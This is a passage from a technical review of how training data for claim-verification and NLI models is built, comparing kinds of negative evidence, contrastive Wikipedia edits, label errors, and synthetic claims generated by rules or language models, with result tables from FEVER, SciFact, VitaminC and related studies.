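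Nearest-page negatives aren't better than random ones for every model. When correct evidence was required, the simple word-frequency network scored 19.42% with random negatives and 19.04% with nearest-page negatives.

The test on whole gold pages gives a reason to train on same-document sentences in particular. In this test, the model received the full text of the pages that held the evidence. The model trained on random sentences still recognised nearly every NEI claim, so its accuracy of 69.05% means it was right about little more than half of the supported and refuted claims. Given only the evidence sentences, it had been right about at least 82% of them. The sentences around the evidence caused much of this drop, though the greater length of the text may have contributed. Neither Thorne and colleagues nor Reddy and colleagues compared same-document negatives with the other two kinds on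 the same test, so the advantage of same-document negatives remains an inference.

### Negatives from the system's own retrieval

Random sentences may not resemble what a pipeline retrieves, so a developer can use the pipeline to choose the negatives. Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018), that year's winning team, did this in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*. They paired each NEI training claim with three to five sentences from the output of their neural sentence selector. They also trained the same classifier with sentences that TF-IDF had selected for the NEI claims, and tested both versions in the same pipeline.

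| Source of NEI training sentences | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, NEI | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 72.6 | 70.4 | 56.3 | 67.23% | 62.48% |
| Their own selector | 75.7 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 69.60% | 66.14% |

This comparison is more informative than the one in DeFactoNLP because only the source of the negatives changed and the classifier was tested in the pipeline where it has to work. The 7-point gain on NEI is substantial, especially since TF-IDF sentences are already related to the claim. Evidently it is not enough for negatives to be on the right subject, and it helps to take them from the same selector that will later supply the evidence.

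The resulting classifier also tolerated extra noise. When Nie and colleagues made their selector less strict, the share of marked evidence among the selected sentences fell from 36.5% to 28.6%, but label accuracy stayed at about 69.7%. The negatives may not be the only reason, because the classifier also received the selector's relevance score for each sentence.

Negatives matter even more when a system searches a large collection. In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) trained a scientific claim verifier with 20 irrelevant abstracts for each SciFact claim. They searched 500,000 biomedical abstracts for the 1,000 most similar to each claim, removed any that annotators had marked as evidence, and drew 20 at random from the rest. They then trained the model again without these negatives.

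| Test on SciFact | Irrelevant abstracts in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System searches for abstracts | No | 38.9 | 80.6 | 52.5 |
| System searches for abstracts | Yes | 73.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Candidate abstracts supplied | No | 81.9 | – | 83.7 |
| Candidate abstracts supplied | Yes | 85.2 | – | 79.9 |

When the system had to search for abstracts, negatives nearly doubled its precision but lowered recall by 9 points. When Wadden and colleagues supplied the candidate abstracts, negatives slightly lowered F1. A developer who tested only with supplied abstracts would have concluded that negatives were harmful. Similarly, a test with gold evidence made random sentences look best for FEVER.

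Some of the gain probably comes from the number of negatives rather than how closely they resemble the claim. Training on 20 irrelevant abstracts per claim teaches the model that most abstracts are irrelevant, which makes it more cautious in general. Wadden and colleagues didn't try 20 random abstracts, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the negatives' number from that of their difficulty. Each result also comes from a single training run.

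These irrelevant abstracts are negatives from other documents. MultiVerS also reads each abstract in full and predicts whether each sentence is part of the evidence. The non-evidence sentences in a relevant abstract therefore act as same-document negatives for choosing the evidence, though not for the verdict.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* that choosing negatives by similarity becomes riskier as retrieval improves, because the highest-ranked "negatives" are increasingly likely to be relevant documents that nobody has labelled. Negatives written by a language model avoid this problem, but in their experiments, adding them to retrieved ones lowered search quality on three of four datasets, because the search model learned to recognise machine-written text instead of irrelevance. Their work concerns search, and a verifier might respond differently. But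 random sentences from the evidence document should be less exposed to both problems, since nobody selects them for similarity and the same Wikipedia editors wrote them and the evidence.

### Evidence that differs by a single fact

A random sentence from the right page usually differs from the evidence in many ways, and a model needs only one of these differences to tell the two apart. The fact-checking dataset VitaminC removes most of them by using slightly different versions of the same evidence. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) takes these versions from Wikipedia's edit history. One edit to the page on the 2020 coronavirus pandemic in Germany changed the number of confirmed cases from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that Germany has had more than 400 confirmed cases, and the new one supports it.

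To find such edits, they collected about 200 million revisions and trained a BERT classifier to pick out those likely to change a fact. Annotators examined about 305,000 of the selected sentences and confirmed a factual change in 107,056. For each of these edits, the annotators wrote two claims where possible, one that only the old version supported and one that only the new version did. They avoided copying exact figures because shared words would have given away the supporting sentence.

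If one version lacked the fact but didn't contradict the claim, the annotators labelled that pair NEI. The training set has about 53,000 of these pairs. They resemble very difficult same-document negatives, in which the uninformative sentence is the evidence without the decisive detail.

This design also removes a shortcut that DeFactoNLP's pairs leave open, because many claims in VitaminC appear once as supported and once as refuted.

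Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on several datasets. They measured how often its prediction changed when they replaced the evidence for a FEVER claim with a version that reversed the correct verdict. They also tested it on real VitaminC edits and on claims that teams in a later FEVER competition had written to fool verification systems.

| Training data | Prediction changed | Real VitaminC edits | Adversarial claims | FEVER |
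|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 55.5% | 54.8% | 62.0% | 95.1% |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 61.9% | 55.9% | 64.0% | 95.6% |
| VitaminC | 84.1% | 86.2% | 71.4% | 74.6% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 85.9% | 86.3% | 68.8% | 94.2% |

The model trained on FEVER alone labeled 95% of FEVER's test pairs correctly, but it didn't change its prediction for almost half of the claims whose evidence had been reversed. For FEVER's NEI claims, Schuster and colleagues had used random sentences from the most similar page, so training with nearest-page negatives apparently doesn't make a model use the decisive detail. Adding VitaminC largely fixed this and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than a point. Adding MultiNLI helped much less, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data.

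They also ran a fairer kind of comparison, which DeFactoNLP lacks. They kept the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted pairs and varied only the share that came from VitaminC. The model did better on the adversarial claims as this share grew. However, the comparison leaves out NEI pairs, so it shows that nearly identical evidence helps a model tell support from refutation, but doesn't show whether it helps the model recognise uninformative text.

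VitaminC costs much more to build than DeFactoNLP's pairs, because people wrote its claims and checked its edits. Annotators also made its "synthetic" part by hand, altering FEVER's evidence to reverse the verdict. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this part makes up 33.4% of the 488,904 pairs and that about 47% of the real edits change a number. The real edits therefore give a model far more practice with counts and dates than with, for example, whether an actor is a vegan.

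### Wrong labels in the automatic pairs

DeFactoNLP's pairs take almost no work to make, but some of their labels must be wrong. One cause is that DeFactoNLP keeps only the first sentence of each piece of evidence. Verifying the claim about the Rodney King riots requires two sentences, and the fact that Los Angeles County is the most populous appears in only one of them. If the other sentence comes first, the pair is still labeled "entailment" even though its remaining evidence contains nothing about population.

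The annotation guidelines also include the claim that Colin Firth is a Gemini. Firth's page gives his birthday as 10 September, and the page on Gemini gives the dates of the sign. The birthday alone refutes the claim only for a reader who already knows those dates. A shortened pair like this isn't exactly wrong, but it trains the model to rely on outside knowledge, contrary to FEVER's instructions to annotators.

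About 17% of FEVER's claims need several sentences of evidence, so a similar share of the entailment and contradiction pairs may be affected. The share could be higher, because annotators sometimes marked a combination of sentences when a single sentence was also enough.

An experiment by Wadden and colleagues suggests that training on incomplete evidence can teach a model to give verdicts without enough support. They identified 46 SciFact examples in which the evidence sentences make sense only with the rest of the abstract. A model trained on isolated evidence sentences found 61% of the correct verdicts from those sentences alone. A model trained on whole abstracts found only 13% when given the same kind of input, because it usually labeled the sentences insufficient. The first model's verdicts were mostly right, but the sentences alone did not justify them.

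The other cause of wrong labels is evidence that annotators failed to mark. Step 3 excludes only marked sentences, and FEVER's annotators marked just 72.36% of the evidence that experts found. If a page has N sentences, of which annotators marked k and missed u that would also settle the claim, the chance that the "neutral" sentence is really evidence is

u / (N − k).

If annotators mark one evidence sentence on a ten-sentence page and miss another, one of the nine possible neutral pairs is wrong, or about 11%. The problem is worse for very general claims. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert marked 34 sentences as evidence, most of them about individual films. If annotators mark only one sentence on a ten-sentence page and five of the others mention film roles, five of the nine possible neutral pairs are wrong, and training on them would teach the model that starring in a comedy is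 not evidence of being an actor.

The average error rate is probably well below 28%, the share of evidence that annotators missed. The experts searched all of Wikipedia, so some of the missed evidence is on other pages, where step 3 can't draw it. Most sentences on a page are also irrelevant to a specific claim. But missed evidence is common enough to matter. The volunteers who re-examined 618 claims after the competition also found 308 new sets of evidence for claims that already had a verdict, and 280 of these sets were single sentences.

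Of the two kinds of error, shortened evidence makes the model give a verdict too often, and unmarked evidence makes it do so too rarely. These effects won't simply cancel out, because the first applies to claims that combine facts and the second to general claims with plenty of support. Both errors also occur in the test pairs, so the macro-F1 of 0.70 partly measures agreement with wrong labels.

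A developer could avoid the first problem by excluding evidence that spans several sentences, or by joining the sentences as Thorne and colleagues did. The second problem is harder to fix. An existing verifier could screen the neutral pairs and discard any sentence it classifies as evidence, but it would also discard the uninformative sentences it misclassifies as evidence, which are the ones a new model most needs in its training data.

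## Generating claims from documents in the target domain

DeFactoNLP's method needs claims that people have already checked. A hospital or a court may have plenty of documents but no such claims, and paying experts to write and label thousands of them is expensive. A developer can instead generate claims from the documents. If a program writes each claim so that a given passage supports it, refutes it or leaves it open, nobody has to label the claim afterwards. This works only if the claim has the intended relation to the passage and resembles the claims people make.

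### Editing sentences by rule

Kryściński and colleagues used this idea to train FactCC, a model that checks summaries of news articles. They had found that summarisation systems' errors mostly involve names, numbers and pronouns, so they wrote rules that introduce the same kinds of errors into sentences from the articles.

1. Pick a random sentence from an article, pair it with the whole article, and label the pair "correct".
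2. Paraphrase the sentence by translating it into another language and back, and label this version "correct" too.
3. Change the meaning of each correct sentence by swapping a name or number for another from the same article, swapping a pronoun, or adding or removing "not". Label the results "incorrect".
4. Repeat or delete a few words at random, so that the model learns to tolerate the clumsy output of summarisation systems.

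For example, "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" becomes incorrect when the program changes "was" to "wasn't". The swapped names and numbers come from the same article, so an incorrect sentence usually stays on the article's subject.

The rules produced 1,003,355 pairs from CNN and Daily Mail articles, about half of them incorrect. A BERT model trained on these pairs had a balanced accuracy of 74.15% on 503 summary sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, compared with only about 52% when BERT was trained on MultiNLI or FEVER. Kryściński and colleagues had removed the neutral pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER to give every model the same two labels, so the training data for those two models contained no sentences that were wrong only because the premise didn't mention what they said.

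Kryściński and colleagues suggest that FactCC did better because it trained on news and on the kinds of errors that summarisation systems make. An experiment in *FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) suggests that much of the benefit came from something else. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI, with or without 100,000 generated pairs, and tested it on four sets of summaries. Three scores are balanced accuracies, and the fourth is the share of articles for which the model ranked a correct summary first. The averages here are recalculated from the four scores, because two of the published averages don't match them.

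| Training data | How the model read the article | Kryściński and colleagues' test set | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whole | 57.9 | 52.7 |
| MultiNLI | One sentence at a time | 72.1 | 66.6 |
| MultiNLI and FactCC's pairs | Whole | 73.9 | 68.7 |
| MultiNLI and Falsesum's pairs | Whole | 83.5 | 74.2 |

Splitting the articles into sentences helped the MultiNLI model almost as much as adding FactCC's pairs did. FactCC may therefore have learned mainly to find the relevant sentence in an article. Its advantage was also small on Falke and colleagues' test, which supplies that sentence. It ranked the incorrect summary sentence above the correct one 30.0% of the time, compared with 32.4% for ESIM.

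Claims generated by rules also contain cues that let a model guess the label without reading the evidence. When Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa on FactCC's sentences without the articles, it still labelled 82% of them correctly, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. One of FactCC's swaps produced "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a model can reject without reading anything else. Most of the FactCC model's remaining mistakes were on summaries with violations of common sense, which are hard to generate with rules.

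### Learning to write plausible errors

Utama and colleagues' Falsesum replaces the rules with a language model. It needs documents with human-written summaries. A program extracts phrases that describe what happened and who was involved from each document and its summary, then blanks out some of them in a summary sentence. The language model, T5, learns to fill the blanks from a shuffled list that includes the right phrases. To generate errors, the program removes the right phrases from the list, so T5 has to use wrong ones. This way, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". In a second mode, T5 learns to invent details instead.

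These errors are harder to spot without the article. RoBERTa labelled 69% of Falsesum's sentences correctly from the sentence alone. When Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the supposedly false summaries, 14% of those with recombined phrases and 19% of those with invented details were consistent with the article. T5 had sometimes filled the gap with the original phrase or an equivalent one. Training on Falsesum still gave the best results in the table, so a model can evidently learn from generated data in which some of the labels are wrong.

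### Turning questions into claims

FactCC and Falsesum have no separate label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. The method in *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation* uses questions to generate claims for all three labels. A program picks a name or number in a passage, and the language model BART writes a question with that answer. A second BART model turns the question and answer into a statement that the passage should support. To produce a statement that the passage should refute, the program replaces the answer with something similar before this step.

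For an NEI claim, the program draws five other sentences from the same Wikipedia article and takes the answer from one of them. For instance, a passage about a riot may not give the number of deaths, while another sentence in the article gives it as 63. The resulting claim is true, but the passage neither supports nor refutes it. DeFactoNLP also takes negatives from the same document, but it keeps the claim and changes the sentence.

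BERT trained on these claims had a macro-F1 of 55.9 on FEVER, compared with 40.7 when trained on MultiNLI and 85.6 when trained on FEVER itself. The generated claims also seem to lack some of FEVER's cues. On supported and refuted claims, RoBERTa trained on generated data scored 78.1 on ordinary FEVER pairs and 77.1 on the pairs that Schuster and colleagues had rebalanced. RoBERTa trained on FEVER fell from 95.1 to 85.5, but still scored higher. Training on generated claims first also helped when only a few human-labelled claims were available. After further training on 50 labelled claims per class, the model trained on generated data scored 78.6 on the rebalanced pairs, compared with 52.9 for a model trained on the labelled claims alone.

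The researchers checked 100 claims for replacement answers that happened to be correct and found two. A question about who produced *Avatar*, for example, has two right answers, James Cameron and Jon Landau. There are probably more label errors than this count includes, because the evidence can fail to refute a replacement even when it is incorrect. In one published example, the evidence is that the film *Highway* won Alia Bhatt a critics' award for best actress. The generated claim that she won an award for best original screenplay for the film is labeled "refuted". But one person can win both awards, so by FEVER's standard the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim.

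The generated claims are also simpler than real ones. In a sample of 200 FEVER claims, 38% of the supported ones and 16% of the refuted ones required common sense or outside knowledge. One such claim is that Slovenia uses the euro, where the only evidence is that the country joined NATO and the European Union.

### Requesting a claim with a given label

BART-gen, which Pan, Zhang and Kan describe in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, leaves the whole task to a language model.

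1. Train BART on FEVER to write claims. Its input is a label, the names that the claim should mention and the evidence, and its output is the claim.
2. Take a piece of evidence from the target domain, choose a name from it at random, and request a claim with a particular label.
3. Repeat with other labels and names until there are six claims for each piece of evidence.
4. Train RoBERTa on these pairs, treating each requested label as correct.

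BART has to learn from FEVER what makes a claim refuted and then apply this to medicine or climate science, so the method moves the transfer problem from the classifier to the generator. The method also seems to have had an advantage that many developers would lack, because people had already selected its evidence for fact-checking datasets.

Pan, Zhang and Kan compared training on the generated claims with training on FEVER. They then trained each model further on 150 real claims from the target dataset, 50 for each label. The table gives macro-F1.

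| Test set | FEVER | Generated claims | FEVER, then 150 real claims | Generated, then 150 real claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER, evidence combined | 45.0 | 46.5 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| Climate-FEVER, single sentences | 48.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| SciFact, abstracts | 45.0 | 47.8 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| SciFact, evidence sentences | 56.2 | 54.6 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| PubHealth | 21.6 | 69.8 | 40.9 | 70.5 |
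| **Average** | **43.3** | **54.1** | **58.1** | **55.9** |

The reported average improvement from generated claims over FEVER is 24.9%, a relative increase from 43.3 to 54.1. Almost all of it comes from PubHealth, where the score rose from 21.61 to 69.82. Without PubHealth, the average rises only from 48.7 to 50.2, or about 3%, and the score on SciFact's evidence sentences falls by 1.5 points. Three of the four remaining test sets have only about 300 claims each, so these small differences could be due to chance.

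Pan, Zhang and Kan think generation helped on PubHealth because the dataset's own training set has very few NEI claims. But this can't explain the advantage over training on FEVER, which has plenty of them. It seems more likely that the FEVER-trained model answered NEI too often, since it did much better on PubHealth when that label was removed. PubHealth's evidence averages 138 tokens and FEVER's 36, so the generated pairs may have taught the model that long passages about health can settle a claim.

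The generated dataset is also at a disadvantage because it is smaller than FEVER. When FEVER was cut to the same number of pairs, the average score excluding PubHealth was 40.7, compared with 50.2 for generated claims. The generated pairs were therefore more useful for training, pair for pair, although the generator had been trained on all of FEVER.

### Wrong labels and further training

Further training on the 150 real claims raised the FEVER-trained model's score by an average of 14.8 points, but raised the score of the model trained on generated claims by only 1.8. The FEVER-trained model then scored between 8 and 17 points higher than the other on three of the five test sets. The model trained on generated claims still scored much higher on PubHealth and one point higher on Climate-FEVER's single sentences.

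The amount of data doesn't explain the result on SciFact. The model trained on the reduced version of FEVER scored 77.4 on the evidence sentences after training on the same 150 claims, 18 points higher than the model trained on generated claims.

Pan, Zhang and Kan suspect that wrong labels are the problem. Two annotators read 90 claims generated by BART-gen for each of four datasets, and about 30% of the claims didn't match their intended label. Most of these errors confused refuted with NEI (not enough information), and about 5% of all the claims were incomplete or unreadable. If a model has learned from thousands of synthetic pairs to treat uninformative evidence as a refutation, training on real examples first has to correct this.

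The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by correcting the labels and retraining. The annotators found about the same share of mismatches for PubHealth, where generation worked best, so the overall error rate is a poor predictor of whether generated claims will help.

Which claims have the wrong labels probably matters more than how many do. If 30% of the "refuted" labels are wrong but the errors are scattered at random, most labels for any kind of claim are still right, so a model with enough examples can learn the right rule. If the errors are concentrated in claims like the one about the screenplay award, nearly every example of that kind has the wrong label, and more data reinforces the mistake. Most of BART-gen's labeling errors are between refuted and NEI, which models trained on SNLI already had trouble telling apart.

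A generator built for the target domain can do better. *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022) combined a claim generator for scientific text with a separate method for negating the generated claims. A verifier trained on these claims reached 90% of the performance of one trained on human-written claims.

### Long documents

By 2025, large language models could write claims with far fewer label errors. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) tested whether such claims help models check claims against long documents. The 600 training documents came from collections of medical papers, government reports, meeting transcripts and stories. GPT-4o summarised each document in at most 1,000 words and wrote claims from the summary. It wrote some claims directly, others from a chain of relations between people or things, and the rest from an argument and the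 reasons for or against it.

Each supported claim has an unverifiable version and a contradictory one. In claims based on chains of relations, all three versions must mention the same entities. For example, one government report shows that staff pay takes up about 90% of spending from senators' office accounts. A supported claim could be that pay is the largest category of this spending. A contradictory version could be that pay is the smallest, and an unverifiable one could add that senators raised pay to keep experienced staff. Because all three versions share a subject, a model has to check what each one says about staff pay to tell them apart.

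Elaraby and Maheswari trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 4,000 pairs at a time. The models only had to decide whether the document supported the claim. The test sets were new claims generated in the same way, sentences from machine-written summaries, and claims about financial reports. The table shows F1 scores, with ranges across six versions of the training data.

| Model and further training | Generated claims | Summaries | Financial reports |
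|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama, one type of generated claim | 0.77–0.82 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Llama, mixed generated claims | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama, ANLI | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama, ANLI and mixed generated claims | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, none | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, one type of generated claim | 0.79–0.82 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.60–0.62 |

Llama gained ten points on financial reports when it trained on both generated claims and ANLI, whose pairs are short and human-written. But training on ANLI alone accounted for six of those points. Even the best version of Llama did no better on these reports than Qwen did without further training. After training, Qwen improved slightly on summaries but got worse on the other two tests, including the one made by the same procedure as its training data.

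Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason. Annotators checked 540 of the claims and agreed with at least 97% of the labels of each kind. But they checked only claims GPT-4o had written directly from the shortest versions of the documents, so the more complicated claims may contain more errors. Qwen may have had little to learn from 4,000 claims of this sort, since it started well ahead of Llama.

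Both models usually did better when the unsupported claims in their training data included contradictions as well as unverifiable details. They also did better when they trained on the first 16,000 tokens of each document instead of the first 4,000.

### Labelling the claim after choosing the evidence

A developer can generate a claim, retrieve evidence for it, and only then decide the label, rather than trust the label the claim was written to fit. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Med-V1*. They used GPT-4o-mini to write two claims for each of a million articles in the medical database PubMed, one that the article should support and one that it should refute. A search model retrieved the ten most relevant articles for each claim. Three language models then judged each pair of claim and article and voted on the label.

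For example, GPT-4o-mini used one article to write the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than a rival drug does. That article supported the claim, but the search found another that refuted it. This method also takes its uninformative evidence from actual search results, an approach that had helped Nie and colleagues' classifier on FEVER.

The final dataset has 1.5 million pairs, 36% of them neutral. Jin and colleagues used it to train two models with three billion parameters each. Average accuracy on five medical test sets rose from 0.511 to 0.728 for one model and from 0.515 to 0.732 for the other. Much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 0.717 and 0.736.

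Three annotators checked 100 pairs and then agreed on a label for each. After the five grades of agreement were reduced to three labels, the dataset's labels matched the agreed ones in 87 cases, while each annotator's first answers matched them in 73 to 78. The 87% is much higher than BART-gen's roughly 70%, though the claims and the generating models also differ. Jin and colleagues didn't measure the benefit of relabelling, because they didn't train a model on the original target labels for GPT-4o-mini's claims.

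Their model was less reliable in use than its test scores suggest. They ran it on about 57,000 statements in clinical guidelines, each paired with the article it cited, and it flagged 5% as contradicted by the article. Reviewers examined 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32 as contradictions. Some of the other flags arose because the statement was badly worded or the abstract left out the relevant result. Real contradictions are also rare in guidelines, which lowers precision.

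Relabelling with models can also overstate the errors. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), for 16% of the generated claims, at least one of two model judges did not label the claim true. Many of these judgments resulted from harmless rounding or from how the data was presented to the judge.

Even correctly labelled false claims may be too easy. According to Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) in *When Verification Fails*, benchmark builders often make a false claim by changing its most prominent detail, as FactCC's rules tend to do. A model can reject such a claim without checking the rest. Liu and colleagues wrote claims whose main point is true but whose error lies in a less prominent part, such as a relationship between two trends. All eight commercial models they tested wrongly accepted more of these claims than of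 the ordinary false ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims about charts but only 60.6% of the new ones. Liu and colleagues didn't train any models on generated claims, but a verifier trained only on prominent errors can do well in training without learning to check the rest of the claim.

### When to use generated claims

Models that started out weak on the target text, such as the small medical models and the FEVER-trained model on PubHealth, showed the clearest gains. Qwen, which was already fairly good at checking long documents, gained little and sometimes lost accuracy. Adding generated claims to human-written pairs also worked better than replacing those pairs, at least for Llama on financial reports.

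Generated claims can also correct a specific weakness in a verifier. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) generated claims that require several facts to verify, and training on them improved a small verifier on two tests of complex reasoning without lowering its scores on other tests. But generated claims have to resemble real ones, and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) argues that existing generators miss the unstated assumptions and shortcuts common in legal writing.

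Label errors matter less when the claims are used to train retrieval, because the training only requires matching each claim to the document it is about. Karisani and Ji compared search models using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. A model trained only on claims generated from the target documents averaged 0.685 on one dataset, the same as a model trained on labelled claims from other topics. Ordinary word matching beat both with 0.711, but the best existing method that combined generated queries with labelled claims reached 0.774.

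To find out whether generation has worked for verdicts, a developer needs some real claims from the target domain. Generated test claims are unsuitable because they share the same patterns and mistakes as the generated training claims. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of text classification, warns that test data from the same generator overstates performance on real messages.

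A few hundred claims are enough to detect a serious failure. Suppose people label 300 real claims, 100 for each label, against the evidence the system retrieves, and the developer tests the model with and without training on generated claims. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 20% of the claims, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 5 points. The developer could then detect a loss as large as the one on SciFact after further training, but not a difference of 1.5 points. Recall on each label has a wider margin of error, about 8 points when recall is near 80%, but it can still show whether the model has started to classify uninformative evidence as a refutation.

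Two people should label each claim and discuss their disagreements, because human labels contain errors too. When Jin and colleagues reviewed 200 of their models' apparent mistakes on the medical test sets, they judged the model's answer acceptable in 127 of them. People should also check about 100 of the generated claims against their requested labels. If 30 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 21% and 40%, and the kinds of errors will show whether the generator is producing false claims when asked for unproven ones, or the reverse.

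If the developer can label another 150 claims, training a FEVER model further on those may work better than generating thousands of synthetic ones, as it did on SciFact.

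## Broad synthetic data and large language models as alternatives

Generating claims for every new domain takes work. A developer could avoid this work by training one model on synthetic data varied enough to suit any domain, or by prompting a large language model without training anything.

### GNLI: one synthetic dataset for many domains

NLI datasets cover few kinds of text, and even MultiNLI's training pairs come from only five genres. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with GNLI ("general NLI").

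1. They showed the language model FLAN-PaLM 2 18 texts from eight domains, such as news and place reviews, and had it write about a thousand more, each with the name of its domain. From the results they chose 38 domains, including legal documents, song lyrics and stories for children.
2. The same model wrote premises for each domain in two lengths, single sentences averaging 21 words and paragraphs averaging 60.
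3. They tuned another model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, on MultiNLI to write a hypothesis for a premise and then the label. This tuning adjusted only 100 vectors added to the model's input, so that the model would learn the task without memorising MultiNLI's pairs.
4. The tuned model wrote one hypothesis and label for each premise, which gave 684,929 pairs, split almost evenly between the three labels.

A much smaller generator, with three billion parameters, often just copied part of the premise or negated it. The large one wrote more inventive hypotheses, and most of its labels were right. Three of the researchers labelled 500 pairs, and at least two of them agreed on 490. GNLI's label matched the majority label for 80% of those, and for 90% of the 344 pairs on which all three agreed.

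To test the data, Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes and ran them on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for checking whether a text is consistent with a source. Five of the datasets contain summaries, three dialogue, and one paraphrases; the other two are FEVER and VitaminC. The table gives the average AUROC, where chance is 50. WANLI is an NLI dataset that people and a language model produced together.

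| Training data | T5-small (60 million parameters) | T5-large (770 million) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Models trained on GNLI beat those trained on the best other single dataset by 6.9 points for T5-small, 3.3 for T5-large and 2.0 for T5-XXL. GNLI is also the largest dataset, but cutting it to the size of MultiNLI hardly changed the results. Its advantage over the other three datasets combined was 6.7 points for T5-small but less than 0.1 for T5-XXL. A developer who can run T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, would therefore do about as well by pooling the older datasets.

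Replacing MultiNLI with GNLI as training data helped claim verification less than it helped other tasks. On FEVER, T5-small's score rose from 89.3 to 90.5 and T5-XXL's from 95.1 to 95.3. The gains on VitaminC were larger, at 6 points for T5-small and 3 for T5-XXL, but training T5-XXL on ANLI gave a higher score than training it on GNLI. The largest gains were on summaries, and on one set of summaries T5-small's score rose from chance to 67.3.

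FEVER scores of around 90 do not contradict the poor transfer that Thorne and colleagues found. TRUE has only two labels, consistent and inconsistent, so a model is not penalized for mistaking missing evidence for a refutation. AUROC measures only how reliably supported claims score higher than the others. The SNLI-trained T5 that Chen and colleagues tested also reliably scored supported claims higher, even though it labelled most neutral pairs contradictions.

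GNLI may not fix that fault, because its generator learned what "contradiction" means from MultiNLI. In one GNLI pair, the premise is a review that calls a restaurant's food fine, and the hypothesis says the food tasted as if it had been microwaved too long. The pair is labeled a contradiction, which is right only if both sentences describe the same meal. GNLI addresses covariate shift by adding new kinds of text, but it keeps the convention of assuming that both sentences describe the same thing, which causes concept shift when the premise is a retrieved sentence. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test how often their models label unrelated evidence as a contradiction.

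### Data for a known target still does better

The same experiments also support in-domain data, because training on an NLI dataset's own data was hard to beat on that dataset's test set. T5-XXL scored 73.4% on ANLI when trained on ANLI and 57.9% when trained on GNLI. On WANLI, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 65.4%. On MultiNLI's test set, training on GNLI was almost as good as training on MultiNLI, but GNLI's generator had learned from MultiNLI. Adding GNLI to each dataset's own training data changed T5-XXL's accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

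TrueTeacher, a 2023 synthetic dataset for checking summaries, allows a more direct comparison. It contains summaries of news articles, written by summarisation models and labelled by a version of FLAN-PaLM 540B. When Hosseini and colleagues trained T5-XXL on TrueTeacher, it averaged 88.1 on TRUE, compared with 85.8 for GNLI. Nearly half of TRUE consists of summaries, so this is roughly a comparison of in-domain and general synthetic data, in which the in-domain data gave better results. Varied data are most useful when the developer doesn't know what text the model will have to check.

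### MiniCheck: claims that depend on several facts

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, also wanted one model for many domains, but they built their data around a particular task, which was checking text written by language models. Sentences in such text often state several facts, and the evidence for one fact may be spread over several sentences. They generated training data in two ways, one of which starts from a claim written by a person:

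1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, and the pair gets the label "supported".
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the sentences left out. If a check by GPT-4 finds that the fact no longer follows from what remains, the pair gets the label "unsupported".
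5. The researchers combine the facts into shorter claims, so that the same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't.

For instance, the claim about the Rodney King riots would be labeled "unsupported" if it were paired with a document that placed the riots in Los Angeles County without calling it the most populous county. With DeFactoNLP's shortened evidence, the same pair could have been labeled "entailment".

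The other method splits a real document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence, which becomes a claim. The researchers then remove sentences from each part one at a time and check which facts in its claim still follow. They also pair each claim with the other two parts of the document. Most of these pairs are probably same-document negatives like DeFactoNLP's, but a model checks whether the new text supports the claim, which reduces the risk of labelling real evidence as uninformative.

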